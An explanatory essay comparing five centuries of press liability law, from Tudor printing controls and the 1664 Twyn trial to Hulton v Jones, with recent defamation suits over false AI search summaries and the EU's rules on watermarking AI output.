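# Press liability since the sixteenth century and the division of blame among AI developers, deployers and users

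## Who makes a printed page and who makes an AI answer

Press liability law determines who is legally responsible when published words cause harm, whether the writer or someone who edited, financed, printed, broadcast or sold them. Since the sixteenth century, lawmakers and judges in Europe and North America have shifted this responsibility many times, for reasons as different as the printer's fixed address and the bookseller's ignorance of what was on the shelves. AI systems that write text on request raise the question again. Several companies may contribute to one false sentence, and often no human wrote it.

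In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax in Nova Scotia, cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after seeing an AI Overview, the summary that Google's software writes and places above its ordinary search results. The summary contained false claims that MacIsaac had been convicted of sexual assault and internet luring and was on the national sex offender registry. MacIsaac later learned that the claims came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same surname, according to Global News' *N.S. fiddler Ashley MacIssac says AI content may have defamed him*. Engineers use the word "hallucination" for a false statement that an AI system produces and presents as fact.

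MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million in February 2026. In the passages of his claim that the radio station CKOM published, he argued that Google had created and operated the tool, that its design was defective, that Google knew or ought to have known it could return false statements, and that a company would have to pay if its human spokesperson had made the same accusations. Powless (2026) reported in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* that the suit ended with a notice of discontinuance on July 29, so no court ruled on these arguments.

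Any of four parties might have been made to pay for the mistake. Journalists wrote the articles that the summary drew on, which were about somebody else. Google trained the model, ran the search page and chose to put the summary at the top. Someone typed the query that prompted the summary. The First Nation acted on the text, and apologised in public when it learned of the mistake. Press law has at various times put the loss on somebody in each of these positions, and has sometimes left it with the victim.

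### The print chain and the AI chain

A printed page passes through a fairly settled series of people. An author writes the text. An editor selects, cuts and corrects it, and a publisher, in the book trade's sense, decides to issue it and pays for publication. The printer sets the type and runs the press. Booksellers, newsagents and libraries distribute copies, and a reader may believe the text, act on it or repeat it.

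In the early English printing trade, one person often did several of these jobs, and the printer mattered most. The first exclusive right to print a work in England went to the printer, not the author, as Newman notes in *The AI Attenuation Problem*, a law student's study of the press as a precedent for AI.

The people who produced and sold a book differed greatly in how much of it they saw. The author knew, or could find out, whether the facts were right. The editor read the whole text before it went out. In a hand-press shop, the compositor picked up every letter, whether or not he understood the text. A bookseller with several thousand titles had read few of them. But they all dealt with the same fixed words, and in principle any of them could check a passage before the first copy was sold.

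The AI chain is shorter. A developer trains a model and supplies it. A deployer builds the model into a service for others. A user types a question and reads, acts on or passes on the answer. The person harmed may be the user, if the answer was bad medical advice, or someone outside the exchange, like MacIsaac. One company can be both developer and deployer. Google develops its own models and deploys them in its search engine, so the lawsuits over its search summaries, which make up much of the recent case law, show little about how a court would divide the blame between a developer and a deployer that were separate firms.

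The European Union's AI Act of 2024 divides these roles differently. A "provider" develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or commissions one, and puts it on the market under its own name. A "deployer" uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A start-up that builds a legal chatbot on another company's model is a deployer in the everyday sense given above but a provider under the Act. A law firm whose staff consult that chatbot is a user in the everyday sense but a deployer under the Act.

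### How an answer arises

The first step is training, for which the developer collects text, now trillions of words, much of it from the web. Most of the people who wrote the text do not know that it is in the collection. A program then works through the collection predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one), and after each batch of predictions it adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to reduce the error. The developer can search and filter the collection, but its staff could never read it all. They also cannot identify which parameters in the finished model hold its information about Ashley MacIsaac.

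The developer then tunes the model further, on sample answers and on people's ratings of answers, until a model that only predicted text behaves like an assistant that answers questions and refuses some requests. A deployer may tune it again, and anyone can tune an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download. Testing at this stage gives the developer error rates. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) cites tests in which about a tenth of Google's AI Overviews contained mistakes, and calculates from five trillion searches a year that this makes 16,000 faulty summaries a second. That figure is too high because it assumes every search produces an Overview, but even a small fraction of it would be a very large number. A company can know from such tests that one answer in ten will be wrong without knowing that MacIsaac's will be.

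The deployer then adds standing instructions, usually called the system prompt, which the software puts in front of every user's message. An airline might write that the assistant must be polite, discuss only travel and follow the published fare rules. The deployer also picks the model, sets the filters, writes the warning under the answer and decides whether to keep logs. It can see all of this but not the training data. Users normally cannot see the instructions, but the developer may be able to if the model runs on its own servers. If the deployer has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer sees nothing from this point on.

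Many services then search the web, or a company's own files, and paste what they find into the model's input along with the question. In a case about perfume imitations, a Berlin regional court, LG Berlin II (2026), said that in Google's two AI search tools the model computes word sequences that probably fit the query, follows the system's directions for summarising, and draws on retrieved third-party pages. The people who wrote those pages take no part in the summary. The deployer is much better placed to check the answer than the developer was during training, because it can compare the answer with a handful of known documents. MacIsaac's trouble seems to have started at this step, when a summary about him drew on pages about another man.

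The prompt is the only part of the input that the user controls, and it can steer the answer. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes an August 2026 search for a German doctor's name together with the word *Freistellung* (release from one's duties). Google's AI Mode answered that he had been suspended, convicted of a crime and involved in several employment lawsuits, but all of these claims concerned a different former professor. The query suggested that the doctor had been released from his duties, but it did not mention a conviction. The user sees the question, the answer and usually some links, and is often the only one who knows what the answer will be used for.

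Sampling produces the actual words. At each position the model computes a score $s_i$ for every token it could write next, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

The model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. The developer or the deployer sets the temperature, $T$. If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the first comes up 73% of the time at $T = 1$ and 88% of the time at $T = 0.5$. A lower temperature makes answers more repeatable, but not necessarily true.

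Nobody reads an AI answer before the user does. LG Berlin II found that Google's tools write a new text for each query and that the answers are therefore not reliably repeatable. Pfitzer therefore advises people who find a false answer about themselves to take a screenshot with the search terms, the date and the time. A person defamed by a newspaper can buy the same paper as everyone else, but an AI answer may exist on one screen for a few minutes. Its victim tends to hear of it by accident, as MacIsaac did from a cancelled booking and the German doctor did from a colleague.

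In print, the person who knew most about a text often also had the most power over it, since an editor read the article and could cut lines from it. With an AI answer, different people hold the knowledge and the power. The developer has the most power over how the model behaves but never sees most individual answers. The deployer controls the setting in which the model is used and may have logs that nobody reads. The user sees the answer but usually cannot tell whether it is true, and the person who could immediately say that it is false has no control over the model or the setting.

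### The legal terms

Liability is legal responsibility for a harm. In criminal cases the state prosecutes, and the defendant may be fined or imprisoned. In civil cases the injured person sues for money or for an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop. Much early press law was criminal. The cases over AI search summaries described here are civil, and the German ones have so far led to injunctions rather than compensation. A Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), forbade Google to repeat certain claims about two publishing companies, under penalty of up to €250,000 for each breach. A court may therefore give different answers on who must stop and who must pay, and may find the first question much easier.

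Liability also varies in how much fault it requires. Strict liability holds a party responsible for harm however careful it was, while negligence requires that the party took less care than a reasonable one would have. English libel law was long strict. In 1940 the Court of Appeal held that a newspaper could be liable to Harold Newstead, a Camberwell hairdresser, over a true report that another Camberwell man of the same name was a bigamist. MacIsaac's complaint about an AI Overview is close to Newstead's.

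Libel is defamation in lasting form, such as writing or a broadcast, and slander is the spoken kind. The details of defamation law differ from place to place. The American activist Robert Starbuck sued Google, alleging that its AI tools invented sexual assault accusations and a criminal record for him. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) listed the elements under Delaware law: a defamatory statement, its publication to a third party, a reference to the plaintiff, the third party's understanding that it is defamatory, and injury. A public figure in the United States must also prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

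"Publication" in libel law requires only that a statement be communicated to one person other than its subject. Google argued that Starbuck had not alleged who received the texts. Judge Adams found the allegations sufficient, including that two people had approached Starbuck about such claims, and refused to dismiss the case on July 24, 2026. The ruling means only that the suit can continue.

### Five centuries of moving the risk

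The timeline below draws on several legal systems, and a rule in one country did not repeal an older rule in another. "Main risk" is also a simplification, since a newsagent who knew about a libel, for instance, could still be held liable after 1885.

| Year | Shift | Who then bore the main risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1538 | Henry VIII's proclamation demands official approval before printing | Printers |
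| 1642 | The House of Commons orders printers to name a consenting author or answer as the author themselves | Named authors, and printers who hid them |
| 1695 | England's licensing law lapses, and prosecution after publication takes its place | Authors, printers and publishers alike |
| 1831 | Belgium's constitution protects publisher, printer and distributor if the author is known and lives in the country | The author |
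| 1881 | France's press law fixes an order of responsible persons | The publication's manager or publisher |
| 1885 | The English Court of Appeal excuses a newspaper seller who had no reason to suspect a libel | Writers, editors and newspaper owners |
| 1935 | An English statute lets a wrongdoer who has paid claim a share from the others | Everyone at fault, in shares |
| 1959 | The US Supreme Court protects broadcasters from libel claims over candidates' speeches that they may not censor | The candidate who spoke |
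| 1964 | The US Supreme Court makes public officials prove actual malice | The official defamed |
| 1991 | A US appeals court declines to treat the contents of a mushroom guide as a product | The reader |
| 1996 | Section 230 of a US statute bars treating online services as the publisher of other people's posts | The person who posted |
| 2000 | An EU directive protects hosts that do not know of illegal content and act once they do | The person who posted, then a host that ignores notice |
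| 2024 | A Canadian tribunal holds Air Canada to what its website chatbot told a customer | The deployer |
| 2024 | The EU extends strict product liability to software, for products sold after December 9, 2026 | The software's maker |
| 2026 | LG München I treats AI Overviews as Google's own content | The company that runs the service |

Some of these shifts look like judgments about knowledge and control. The newspaper seller of 1885 had not read the paper, and the broadcaster of 1959 had no right to cut the speech. Others are harder to explain that way. A Tudor printer was easy to find because a press is heavy and noisy, and the American judges of 1964 wanted critics of officials to be able to make honest mistakes. Whether the print rules suit AI depends on which of these motives mattered most. If blame mostly followed what a party knew and could control, the rules should carry over to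 developers, deployers and users once it is clear what each can see and change. If it followed convenience, the ability to pay or a wish to protect a young industry, the rules reflect policy choices that lawmakers would have to make again.

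## Liability for whoever can be found: printers, licences and named authors, 1530 to 1695

Traceability means that officials or a victim can use a text to find a person whom a court can summon. Guilt depends on what that person did and what they knew or intended. An anonymous author may be guilty but out of reach, while the printer of the same pamphlet has a shop, a trade to lose and neighbours who hear the press at night. From about 1530, rulers in Germany, France and England built their press laws largely around printers, punishing them in the author's place and also pressuring them to name the author.

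Hand printing made it practical to hold printers liable, because they were easier to find than authors. A press was a heavy wooden frame that needed its own room, usually two workers and a large stock of metal type. Few people had the training, and most of those who did belonged to a guild. An author needed only a pen and somebody to carry the manuscript.

### Names, licences and type

The diets of the Holy Roman Empire, assemblies of its princes and cities, began to regulate printing soon after Luther's condemnation in 1521. The diet at Speyer in 1529 required officials to inspect every new text before anyone printed it. In 1530 the diet at Augsburg gave the emperor supervision of the trade, according to the Katholische Akademie in Bayern's *Banned books and censorship*, and required printers across the Empire to put their name and town on what they printed. An ordinance of 1548 also required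 the author's name. In 1570 a diet at Speyer allowed presses only in free imperial cities, princely residences and university towns, where officials could watch them.

The rule that printers put their name on the title page, the imprint, let officials trace a book back to the shop after it had travelled. It also let a constable who could not follow a dispute about the Mass spot an offence, because he could see that a name was missing. Printers of dangerous books left the name off or invented one, so the rule worked best against people who had little to hide.

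In France the crown first encouraged printing with commercial privileges. Rideau's *Commentary on the French Censorship Act of 1547* describes how Henri II replaced his father's fairly pragmatic censorship with a more systematic kind as the conflict with the Huguenots (French Protestants) worsened. His Edict of Châteaubriant of June 1551 had 46 articles, 14 of them on censorship. Booksellers had to display the Paris theology faculty's list of banned books beside their own list of books for sale, and the faculty's delegates inspected each shop twice a year, according to the timeline site Time.Graphics. The edict also banned printing in secret places. Each book had to carry the author's name, the date, and the master printer's name, address and mark, and the master answered for errors that his workers made under his name.

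English governments regulated printing through the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers, whose 1557 charter let its officers search the premises of anyone in the trade. In 1637 the Star Chamber, a royal court that sat without a jury, issued a decree requiring authors or publishers to submit two copies of a text for approval. The licenser kept one so that nobody could alter the text afterwards without his knowledge, according to British History Online's *The Star Chamber on printing, 1637*. Printers had to name themselves and the author. The decree limited London to twenty master printers and the kingdom to four founders, who cast the metal type.

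The Star Chamber also regulated printing equipment. A carpenter could not build a press, a smith could not forge its ironwork and a founder could not cast type until he had told the Stationers' Company who the customer was. This gave the Company a register of presses, and it could search for any that were not listed. A carpenter who failed to report an order broke the law, but the decree did not make him liable for what the press later printed.

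Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641, and the decree fell with it. After the Restoration of 1660, Parliament revived most of the scheme in the Licensing Act of 1662. *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (Deazley, 2008) points out that the Act drew on both the decree and the printing acts passed in the years without a king. The Act capped the number of master printers at twenty and founders at four, and required people to notify the Stationers before setting up a press or letting a building to a printer (*Licensing of the Press Act 1662*, section headings). Royal messengers and Company officers could search houses and shops for illegal work.

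### Four trials in February 1664

Roger L'Estrange, who hunted illegal printers for the government, learned in October 1663 that a press in Cloth Fair, near Smithfield in London, was running at night. He arrived before dawn with a constable, a royal messenger and a printer named Thomas Mabb, and they heard it from outside. Nobody opened the door for about half an hour, until L'Estrange sent for a smith's hammer. Upstairs they found type that somebody had hurriedly broken up, except for one intact corner that matched a freshly printed sheet. Hundreds of wet sheets lay at the foot of a back stair and next door. The text, *A Treatise of the Execution of Justice*, taught that the people had a duty to execute judgment on magistrates who perverted justice.

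The details come from *An Exact Narrative of the Trial and Condemnation of John Twin* (1664), which the government published as a warning to the trade. It is hardly neutral, since Mabb, a prosecution witness, printed it, and it includes an appendix disputing Twin's last words. But it gives the defendants' answers at length.

The printer, John Twyn (spelled "Twin" in the narrative), was charged with high treason. He told the court he had never read a line of the book. His apprentice, Joseph Walker, testified that Twyn had given him the manuscript, set some of the type himself, worked the press and brought back corrected proofs within an hour and a half. L'Estrange and two others recalled that Twyn had called the text "mettlesome stuff". Lord Chief Justice Hyde answered that nobody could set a text in type without reading it. The jury, half of them booksellers and printers, took about half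 an hour to convict.

Hyde had told Twyn that the best amends he could make was to name the author, and that he could expect no mercy otherwise. L'Estrange had already suggested that naming the author might earn him mercy. According to the official who recorded his examination before the trial, Twyn said that a maid who worked for the bookseller Elizabeth Calvert had brought him the manuscript and paid him forty shillings towards the job. In court Twyn admitted only to having said that the maid had paid him for work, without naming this book, and he insisted that he had never known who the author was. But he told the prison chaplain that it was not his principle to betray the author, and "better one suffer, than many". The court never learned who had written the book, and Twyn was hanged and quartered and his head set over Ludgate.

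Two days later the same jury tried three other men over *The Speeches and Prayers*, a collection of the last words of men executed in 1660 for their part in the death of Charles I. They were charged with a misdemeanour, which Hyde called a mercy because he considered the book treason.

Thomas Brewster, a bookseller, and two partners had ordered a first printing of 3,000 copies of the book. Brewster was also on trial for *The Phoenix*, a collection of older sermons and tracts in favour of the Scottish Presbyterian cause. "Booksellers do not use to read what they sell," he told the court, adding that they seldom got past the title. He said that no licenser had been in office at the time and that other printers had already issued everything in *The Phoenix* with a licence. Hyde replied that the law inferred malice from the act of publishing, as it did when one man killed another. He also rejected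 Brewster's trade as a defence, since a lawyer might plead a client's case against the king but could not talk sedition while doing so.

Simon Dover, a printer, pointed out that no witness had seen him print a page. He said that printers often held sheets that others had printed, and that he worked to feed his family. Hyde replied that a thief could say the same. A bookbinder had collected sheets from Dover's house, where more were hanging on lines, and Dover had refused to release them until Brewster and his partner Calvert had agreed. Hyde told the jury that they could infer knowledge from circumstances like these.

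Nathan Brooks, also a bookbinder, had taken some 200 stitched copies and passed 40 or 50 of them to another man in the trade. He said he was "only a bare workman" and had known nothing but the title. Hyde thought knowing the title was enough to make him liable. Lodgers in Brooks's house testified that he had tried to leave a copy with them when L'Estrange came to search.

The jury found Brewster guilty of selling one book and publishing the other, Dover guilty as charged, and Brooks guilty of selling. Hyde fined Brewster 100 marks (about £67) and the others 40 marks each. All three had to stand in the pillory on two days, confess in words the court would choose, stay in prison for as long as the king pleased, and then give security of £400 each that they would publish only approved books. Hyde also announced a rule for the whole trade, that a printer "must not say, He knew not what was in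 it". English judges later allowed booksellers a defence close to ignorance of a book's contents.

Hyde's rule made it irrelevant whether the defendants knew, yet he and the prosecutors spent much of the two days proving that they did. They asked why Brewster's shop had kept *The Speeches* off the stall where new titles normally lay open, and why his copies of *The Phoenix* were in a hole in an upstairs wall. They seem to have expected a jury of tradesmen to want evidence that the men knew.

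Traceability decided who was tried and who gave evidence. The printer Thomas Creeke had produced the first 36 pages of *The Speeches*, knew what was in it, and had told the Lord Mayor that if twenty more were hanged he would probably print their speeches too. Hyde told him in open court that he deserved to be hanged, drawn and quartered. But Creeke had given L'Estrange information while a prisoner at Ludgate, and he testified for the Crown and was not charged. The same was true of George Thresher, who had stitched hundreds of copies of the book that ruined Brooks.

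The prosecution relied on type, ornaments and written records. Creeke recognised his own type on the page and could show where his share of the printing ended. L'Estrange had traced the ornamental border in another pamphlet to an identical one in Dover's shop. One judge asked whether booksellers wrote down their sales, and Brewster's shop assistant answered that they did not for pamphlets, and that the money went into a box. But Brewster had written the binder a note of the booksellers who were to receive *The Phoenix*, and L'Estrange had found Brooks's notes of his deliveries. These records helped to convict both men.

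### How the author became answerable

The House of Commons had tried another way of reaching authors twenty-two years before Twyn's trial. After the Star Chamber was abolished, London's presses were turning out pamphlets that nobody had approved, including invented speeches attributed to real members of Parliament. On January 29, 1642, the Commons told the Stationers to see that printers issued nothing without the author's name and consent. Any printer who notoriously broke this rule would face proceedings "as both Printer and Author". A printer could thus escape the heavier blame by identifying the writer. The consent requirement also protected writers, since it forbade printers to publish their work, or put their names on someone else's, without asking.

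Under the 1662 Act the printer had to put his own name on every book but declare the author's only if an official required it. A cautious author could therefore stay off the title page, but a printer who refused to identify him took a serious risk, as Twyn found.

In his 1969 lecture "What Is an Author?", the French philosopher Michel Foucault argued that texts began to have authors, other than mythical or sacred figures, to the extent that authors could be punished. In his account, speaking and writing were at first risky acts, and texts became a kind of property, with rules about copying, only around the end of the eighteenth century. The sixteenth-century laws fit his argument well, because officials wanted a name on the title page so that they would have somebody to arrest.

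The historian Roger Chartier accepted much of this but objected to the dates. In *The Order of Books* he pointed to manuscripts of the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries that gathered the works of a single living or recent writer, such as Petrarch or Christine de Pizan, and presented them as that person's. Readers and patrons had therefore attached works to named authors well before any printing law. Twyn's case raises a further difficulty, because the Crown punished the printer severely without having an author, so punishment did not depend on authorship. Foucault's claim explains why states made the naming of authors compulsory better than it explains how works came to be attached to authors.

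Jody Greene, a literary scholar, extended the argument to copyright in *The Trouble with Ownership* (2005). The Licensing Act, which had restricted printing to London, York, Oxford and Cambridge, lapsed in 1695 after MPs declined to renew it. Bristol had a press within the month, and the number of presses in London grew from about 50 to about 150 in ten years. The old register of presses was now useless, but the government still wanted to hold people responsible for books. In 1704 Daniel Defoe proposed that the last seller of any book with no name in it should be treated as its author. He also complained that it was unjust to punish writers for their books while letting pirates copy them freely. The Statute of Anne, passed in 1710, gave authors a time-limited right to their books. Greene argues that this right also exposed them to liability, because a writer who claimed a book as property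 admitted responsibility for it.

Her argument explains why a government that disliked pamphleteers would give them rights, but the effect was weaker in practice. Many writers went on publishing anonymously and sold their copyright to a bookseller, who entered the title in the Stationers' register. An author who wanted neither the money nor the credit could hide as before.

### Marks, logs and open weights

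MacIsaac had no trouble finding Google, because a company that runs its own AI service is as easy to find as a Tudor printer. Tracing becomes a problem when output circulates outside the service with no sign of where it came from, especially if somebody made it to deceive. The first step is to connect the output to a machine, and the EU now has a rule on that. A log could then connect the output to a session, and an account or a payment could connect the session to a person.

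Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable way. The duty began on August 2, 2026 for new systems and on December 2 for those already on the market (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). Providers who don't comply risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Because the duty applies to systems, not models, it also covers application builders who use another company's model (Paul, Weiss, *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*). Deployers must separately disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

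The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary text that independent experts drafted and about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. Signatories generally put a digitally signed note in the file's metadata marking the content as artificial, and an invisible watermark in the content itself. Plain text that a user copies and pastes cannot carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark.

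A text watermark usually works at the sampling step. In one method, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the software uses a secret rule to pick a random-looking half of the vocabulary at each position and adds a small bonus to those tokens' scores before drawing. Someone who knows the rule then counts the favoured tokens. If $g$ of $n$ tokens are favoured, the evidence for a watermark is

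$$z = \frac{g - n/2}{\sqrt{n/4}}$$

Suppose the bonus raises the favoured share from 50% to 60%. Then $z$ is 6.3 for a text of 1,000 tokens, which almost never happens by chance. For 200 tokens it is 2.8, and about three unmarked texts in a thousand would score as high. For a sentence of 25 tokens it is only 1, which about one unmarked sentence in five would reach, so a sentence accusing a man of a crime is short enough to escape detection. Because short texts are hard to detect reliably, the signatories may exempt very short texts and may restrict their detectors for plain text to verified experts.

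A reader learns less from the mark than from a sixteenth-century imprint. The Code only encourages signatories to include the AI company's name. But each signatory must offer a free tool that checks whether content came from its own system, so a positive result identifies the company, though not the user, if the reader thinks to try that company's tool. The Code makes logging outputs optional and expressly creates no general commitment to keep prompts. A company that does log must let users control what it stores and for how long. The AI Act makes logging compulsory for high-risk systems, which include some hiring and policing software but not ordinary chatbots, and lawmakers have postponed those duties.

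A stricter rule on the model of 1642 would let a deployer escape blame by naming the user and treat the deployer as the author if it could not. This makes some sense for a deliberate fake, since the user chose the false content and is the nearest thing to its author. For a hallucination, the rule would blame the wrong person. A complete log would show that the user who typed MacIsaac's name did not ask the system to invent a conviction. The rule would also push every deployer to record and identify every user, including people who ask about an illness or a violent husband, and the notes that L'Estrange found show how such records can help a prosecutor enforce bad laws. Keeping logs for a short time and releasing them on a court order would be closer to the 1662 rule on authors' names, with a judge in place of the official.

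Most of these tools fail with open-weight models. A user who downloads one and runs it at home leaves no log with anybody, and can delete the few lines of code that add a sampling watermark. An early draft of the Code suggested that developers of such models build marks into the weights during training, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. The final text only encourages model-level watermarking. Other signatories must forbid users to remove the metadata, but those who release models under an open-source licence need only say in the documentation that users should keep it. A private person who makes a deepfake for non-professional purposes is not a deployer under the Act, so the labelling duty does not apply to them.

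The developer is then the only party anyone can easily find, and a rule that followed traceability would make it pay for texts it never saw and could not stop. The old press laws do not support going that far against a toolmaker, whose duty under the decree of 1637 was to say who had ordered the press. Even that duty would achieve little here, because the carpenter who built a press knew his customer, while a developer that posts a model for download may know only an internet address, and people can copy the file from one another without its knowledge.

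## Whose words are they? Writing, repeating and adopting a statement

Libel law mostly starts from the idea that people answer for a statement because it is theirs. A printer's address on the title page allows a court to summon him, but it does not make the words his. The author of a statement decides what it asserts. A person who repeats it passes on someone else's assertion, with or without naming the source. A person who adopts it did not write it but endorses it, or presents it so that it appears to be their own. A newspaper repeats a news agency's story by running it, and adopts the story if an editorial in the same issue vouches for it.

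Under the common law, the judge-made law of England and the countries that inherited it, someone who repeats a libel is generally as liable as its author, so it has mattered little whether a person wrote, repeated or adopted a statement. The distinction matters a lot in Germany, where a company that only passes on other people's words usually has a defence. Google therefore has good reason to describe an AI summary as other people's words in a new format.

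### Repeating a libel

English judges once allowed a defence for people who repeated an accusation. In *Lord Northampton's Case* (1612), the judges in the Star Chamber accepted that someone who named his source when repeating an accusation could defend himself by proving that the source had really said it. The victim could then sue the source. In 1642 the Commons offered printers a similar bargain, under which a printer who named the author could avoid the author's share of the blame.

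The courts abandoned the defence in 1829. In *De Crespigny v Wellesley* the defendant had published a written libel and pleaded that he had named its author at the time. Chief Justice Best rejected the plea because a printed libel travels to places where nobody knows its author, so readers there cannot tell from the name whether he is credible. In 1963 Lord Devlin stated the modern rule that, for the purposes of libel, "a hearsay statement is the same as a direct statement". A newspaper that reports a rumour of fraud must therefore prove the fraud, not just that the rumour existed. The law makes exceptions, such as for fair reports of what people say in court or in Parliament.

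The rule makes sense because each repetition reaches new readers, and a respected publisher that repeats a claim can do more damage than the obscure source it came from. Both points apply to a search engine that puts a claim from an unknown blog at the top of its results page.

The Texas Lawbook applied the rule to Meta, which Robert Starbuck had sued before he sued Google. Meta's model Llama had told users that he was arrested over the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. On the article's reading of Delaware law, Meta was liable for letting Llama republish the claim, even though Meta did not originate it. Meta settled in August 2025, so no court ruled on the argument. The argument also assumes that Llama was repeating an existing claim, but nobody knows what source, if any, led Llama to make it. If there was no source, Meta's position was closer to that of an author.

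AI systems make false statements about people in several ways, and only some of them resemble repetition. According to *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, most of the earlier American suits were about outright invention. In *Battle v. Microsoft* the software had merged documents about two men with similar names. The two newest suits, the eighth and ninth by the blog's count, concern summaries that overstated the accusations in real documents, which is also a common complaint against newspapers. An accurate summary of a false article is plain repetition. A summary that exaggerates is partly new, and one that gives a man somebody else's criminal record makes a claim found in none of its sources.

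### The other Artemus Jones

In 1908 the *Sunday Chronicle*, a Manchester newspaper, printed a light piece by its Paris correspondent about a motor festival in Dieppe. It described Artemus Jones, a churchwarden from Peckham, enjoying himself there with a woman who was not his wife. The writer thought he had made the man up. But a barrister named Thomas Artemus Jones, who had once written for the paper, sued its owners. He was not a churchwarden, did not live in Peckham and had not been in Dieppe. At the trial he accepted that neither the writer nor the editor had been thinking of him, but he called friends who had read the piece and believed it was about him. The jury awarded him £1,750. The Court of Appeal upheld the verdict by two to one, and the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld it in *Hulton v Jones* (1910).

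Lord Loreburn, who gave the leading speech, held that a libel consists in using language that people who know the circumstances would reasonably take to defame the plaintiff. A defendant could not escape liability by showing that he "intended in his own breast not to defame". Honest belief was already no defence for a publisher who printed a falsehood about a real man, and Loreburn saw no reason to treat a mistake about the man's identity more leniently.

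He relied mainly on how readers understand words. Defenders of strict liability have since built a fuller argument around that point:

1. A libel does its damage in readers' minds, and what they believe depends on the words and on what they already know. The writer's intention makes no difference to them.
2. The publisher chose to print the text and earned money from it. The victim chose nothing.
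3. The publisher can check a text before it appears, and can insure against the mistakes it misses. The victim can do neither.
4. Only the publisher knows what it meant. If victims had to prove intention, dishonest publishers would plead coincidence and usually get away with it.
5. Once the harm is done, somebody innocent will bear the loss whichever way the court decides.

On this view the loss should fall on the publisher.

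The obvious objection is that the rule punishes innocent error. Supporters can answer that damages compensate the victim rather than punish the publisher, but a jury's award for a lost reputation is not tied to any measured loss, and a large one feels much like a fine. The argument that the rule encourages checking is also weak in Jones's own case. No amount of care would have found every Artemus Jones in the country, so the rule could make the paper more careful only by scaring it off invented names. Lord Justice Fletcher Moulton, who dissented in the Court of Appeal, thought that a text was about the plaintiff only if its writer had meant him.

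English law later moved some way towards the objectors. In 1952 Parliament let a publisher who had taken reasonable care avoid damages by offering a correction and an apology, and a 1996 statute replaced this with a procedure under which the publisher also offers compensation. In 2001 an English judge refused to extend *Hulton* to a woman who happened to look like the model in an advertisement for a pornographic website, because publishers could not guard against such a resemblance. The US Supreme Court went further in 1974, holding that states may not impose liability for defamation on the press without some fault.

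Even where the law requires fault, as American law does, a publisher can be liable for an honest mistake if it was careless. In August 2026 a federal jury in Alabama awarded $9.25 million to Kai Spears, a former college basketball player. *The New York Times* had reported, on the word of an anonymous source, that he was in a car at the scene of a fatal shooting, and corrected the story days later. A spokesman for the paper said that the jury had found it liable for "an honest mistake", according to the Associated Press' *New York Times correction over a college basketball player wrongly named* (2026).

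The case for strict liability is stronger against an AI search summary than it was against the *Sunday Chronicle*. The newspaper could have avoided its mistake only by searching for a man it did not know existed. Google could probably have caught the MacIsaac mix-up by comparing the summary with its sources, though that check is much harder for answers a model gives from its training alone. Intention would be even harder to prove than in Jones's case, because no person meant anything by the sentence about MacIsaac. A rule that required intention would leave nobody liable for a hallucination.

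### The Munich judgment

In January 2026 somebody searched Google for the name of a Munich publisher's online shop together with *Betrugsmasche* (scam), a word that Google's autocomplete had suggested. Two searches six days apart each produced an AI Overview that opened with "Yes". Together, the overviews accused the shop of subscription traps, of sending bills after phone calls that never took place, and of changing names to avoid being traced. They also advised customers on what to do. Both cited a law firm's warning about a different business, which did not mention the publisher.

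The publisher and one of its subsidiaries sued, and on May 28, 2026 LG München I granted an interim injunction against most of the claims. German law distinguishes between a direct and an indirect *Störer* (roughly, a disturber). A direct *Störer* has caused the harm by its own conduct and must stop whether or not it was at fault. An indirect one has only contributed to the harm, and a search engine in that position need not act until somebody points out an obvious violation. The case therefore depended on whether the overviews were Google's own statements.

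The court relied partly on the form of the overviews. An ordinary results page lists links and short extracts, but the overviews answered the question, arranged the material under their own headings and added recommendations. No linked page had that structure. The judges put more weight on content. No linked page connected the publisher with the dubious business or contained the claim that it kept changing its name, so these claims came only from Google.

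The court also reasoned that Google was responsible for its AI because it had introduced the system, offered it to users, and alone had influence over the algorithms. If a travel site ran its search page on a licensed model, the site would offer the tool, but the developer would have most of the influence over the algorithms. The judgment does not settle which of them should be responsible in that case.

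The court's last main ground was that some victims would otherwise have nobody to sue. They could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the claims. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, victims whose cases took some investigation could not sue Google either. This is a good reason to hold someone responsible, but it is not evidence that the words were Google's. It resembles the Tudor reason for punishing printers, which was that the authorities needed someone they could reach.

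Google argued that sensible users know AI text can be wrong and can check it against the links. The judges answered that the possibility of disproving a statement does not normally excuse the person who made it. German courts already protect people against front-page headlines that mislead readers who never open the paper, and the judges applied the same reasoning to a summary that was complete in itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. They added that the summary would hardly offer the convenience Google claimed if users had to read every link.

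The older rulings on search engines did not help Google either. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled that search engines have no general duty to check the pages they find. Its main reasons were that the internet would be unusable without search engines and that their operators have no contact with the people who write the pages. The Munich judges found that neither reason applied to the overviews, because people can navigate the internet with links alone and Google can compare a summary with its sources without contacting anybody. Google claimed at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but offered no evidence.

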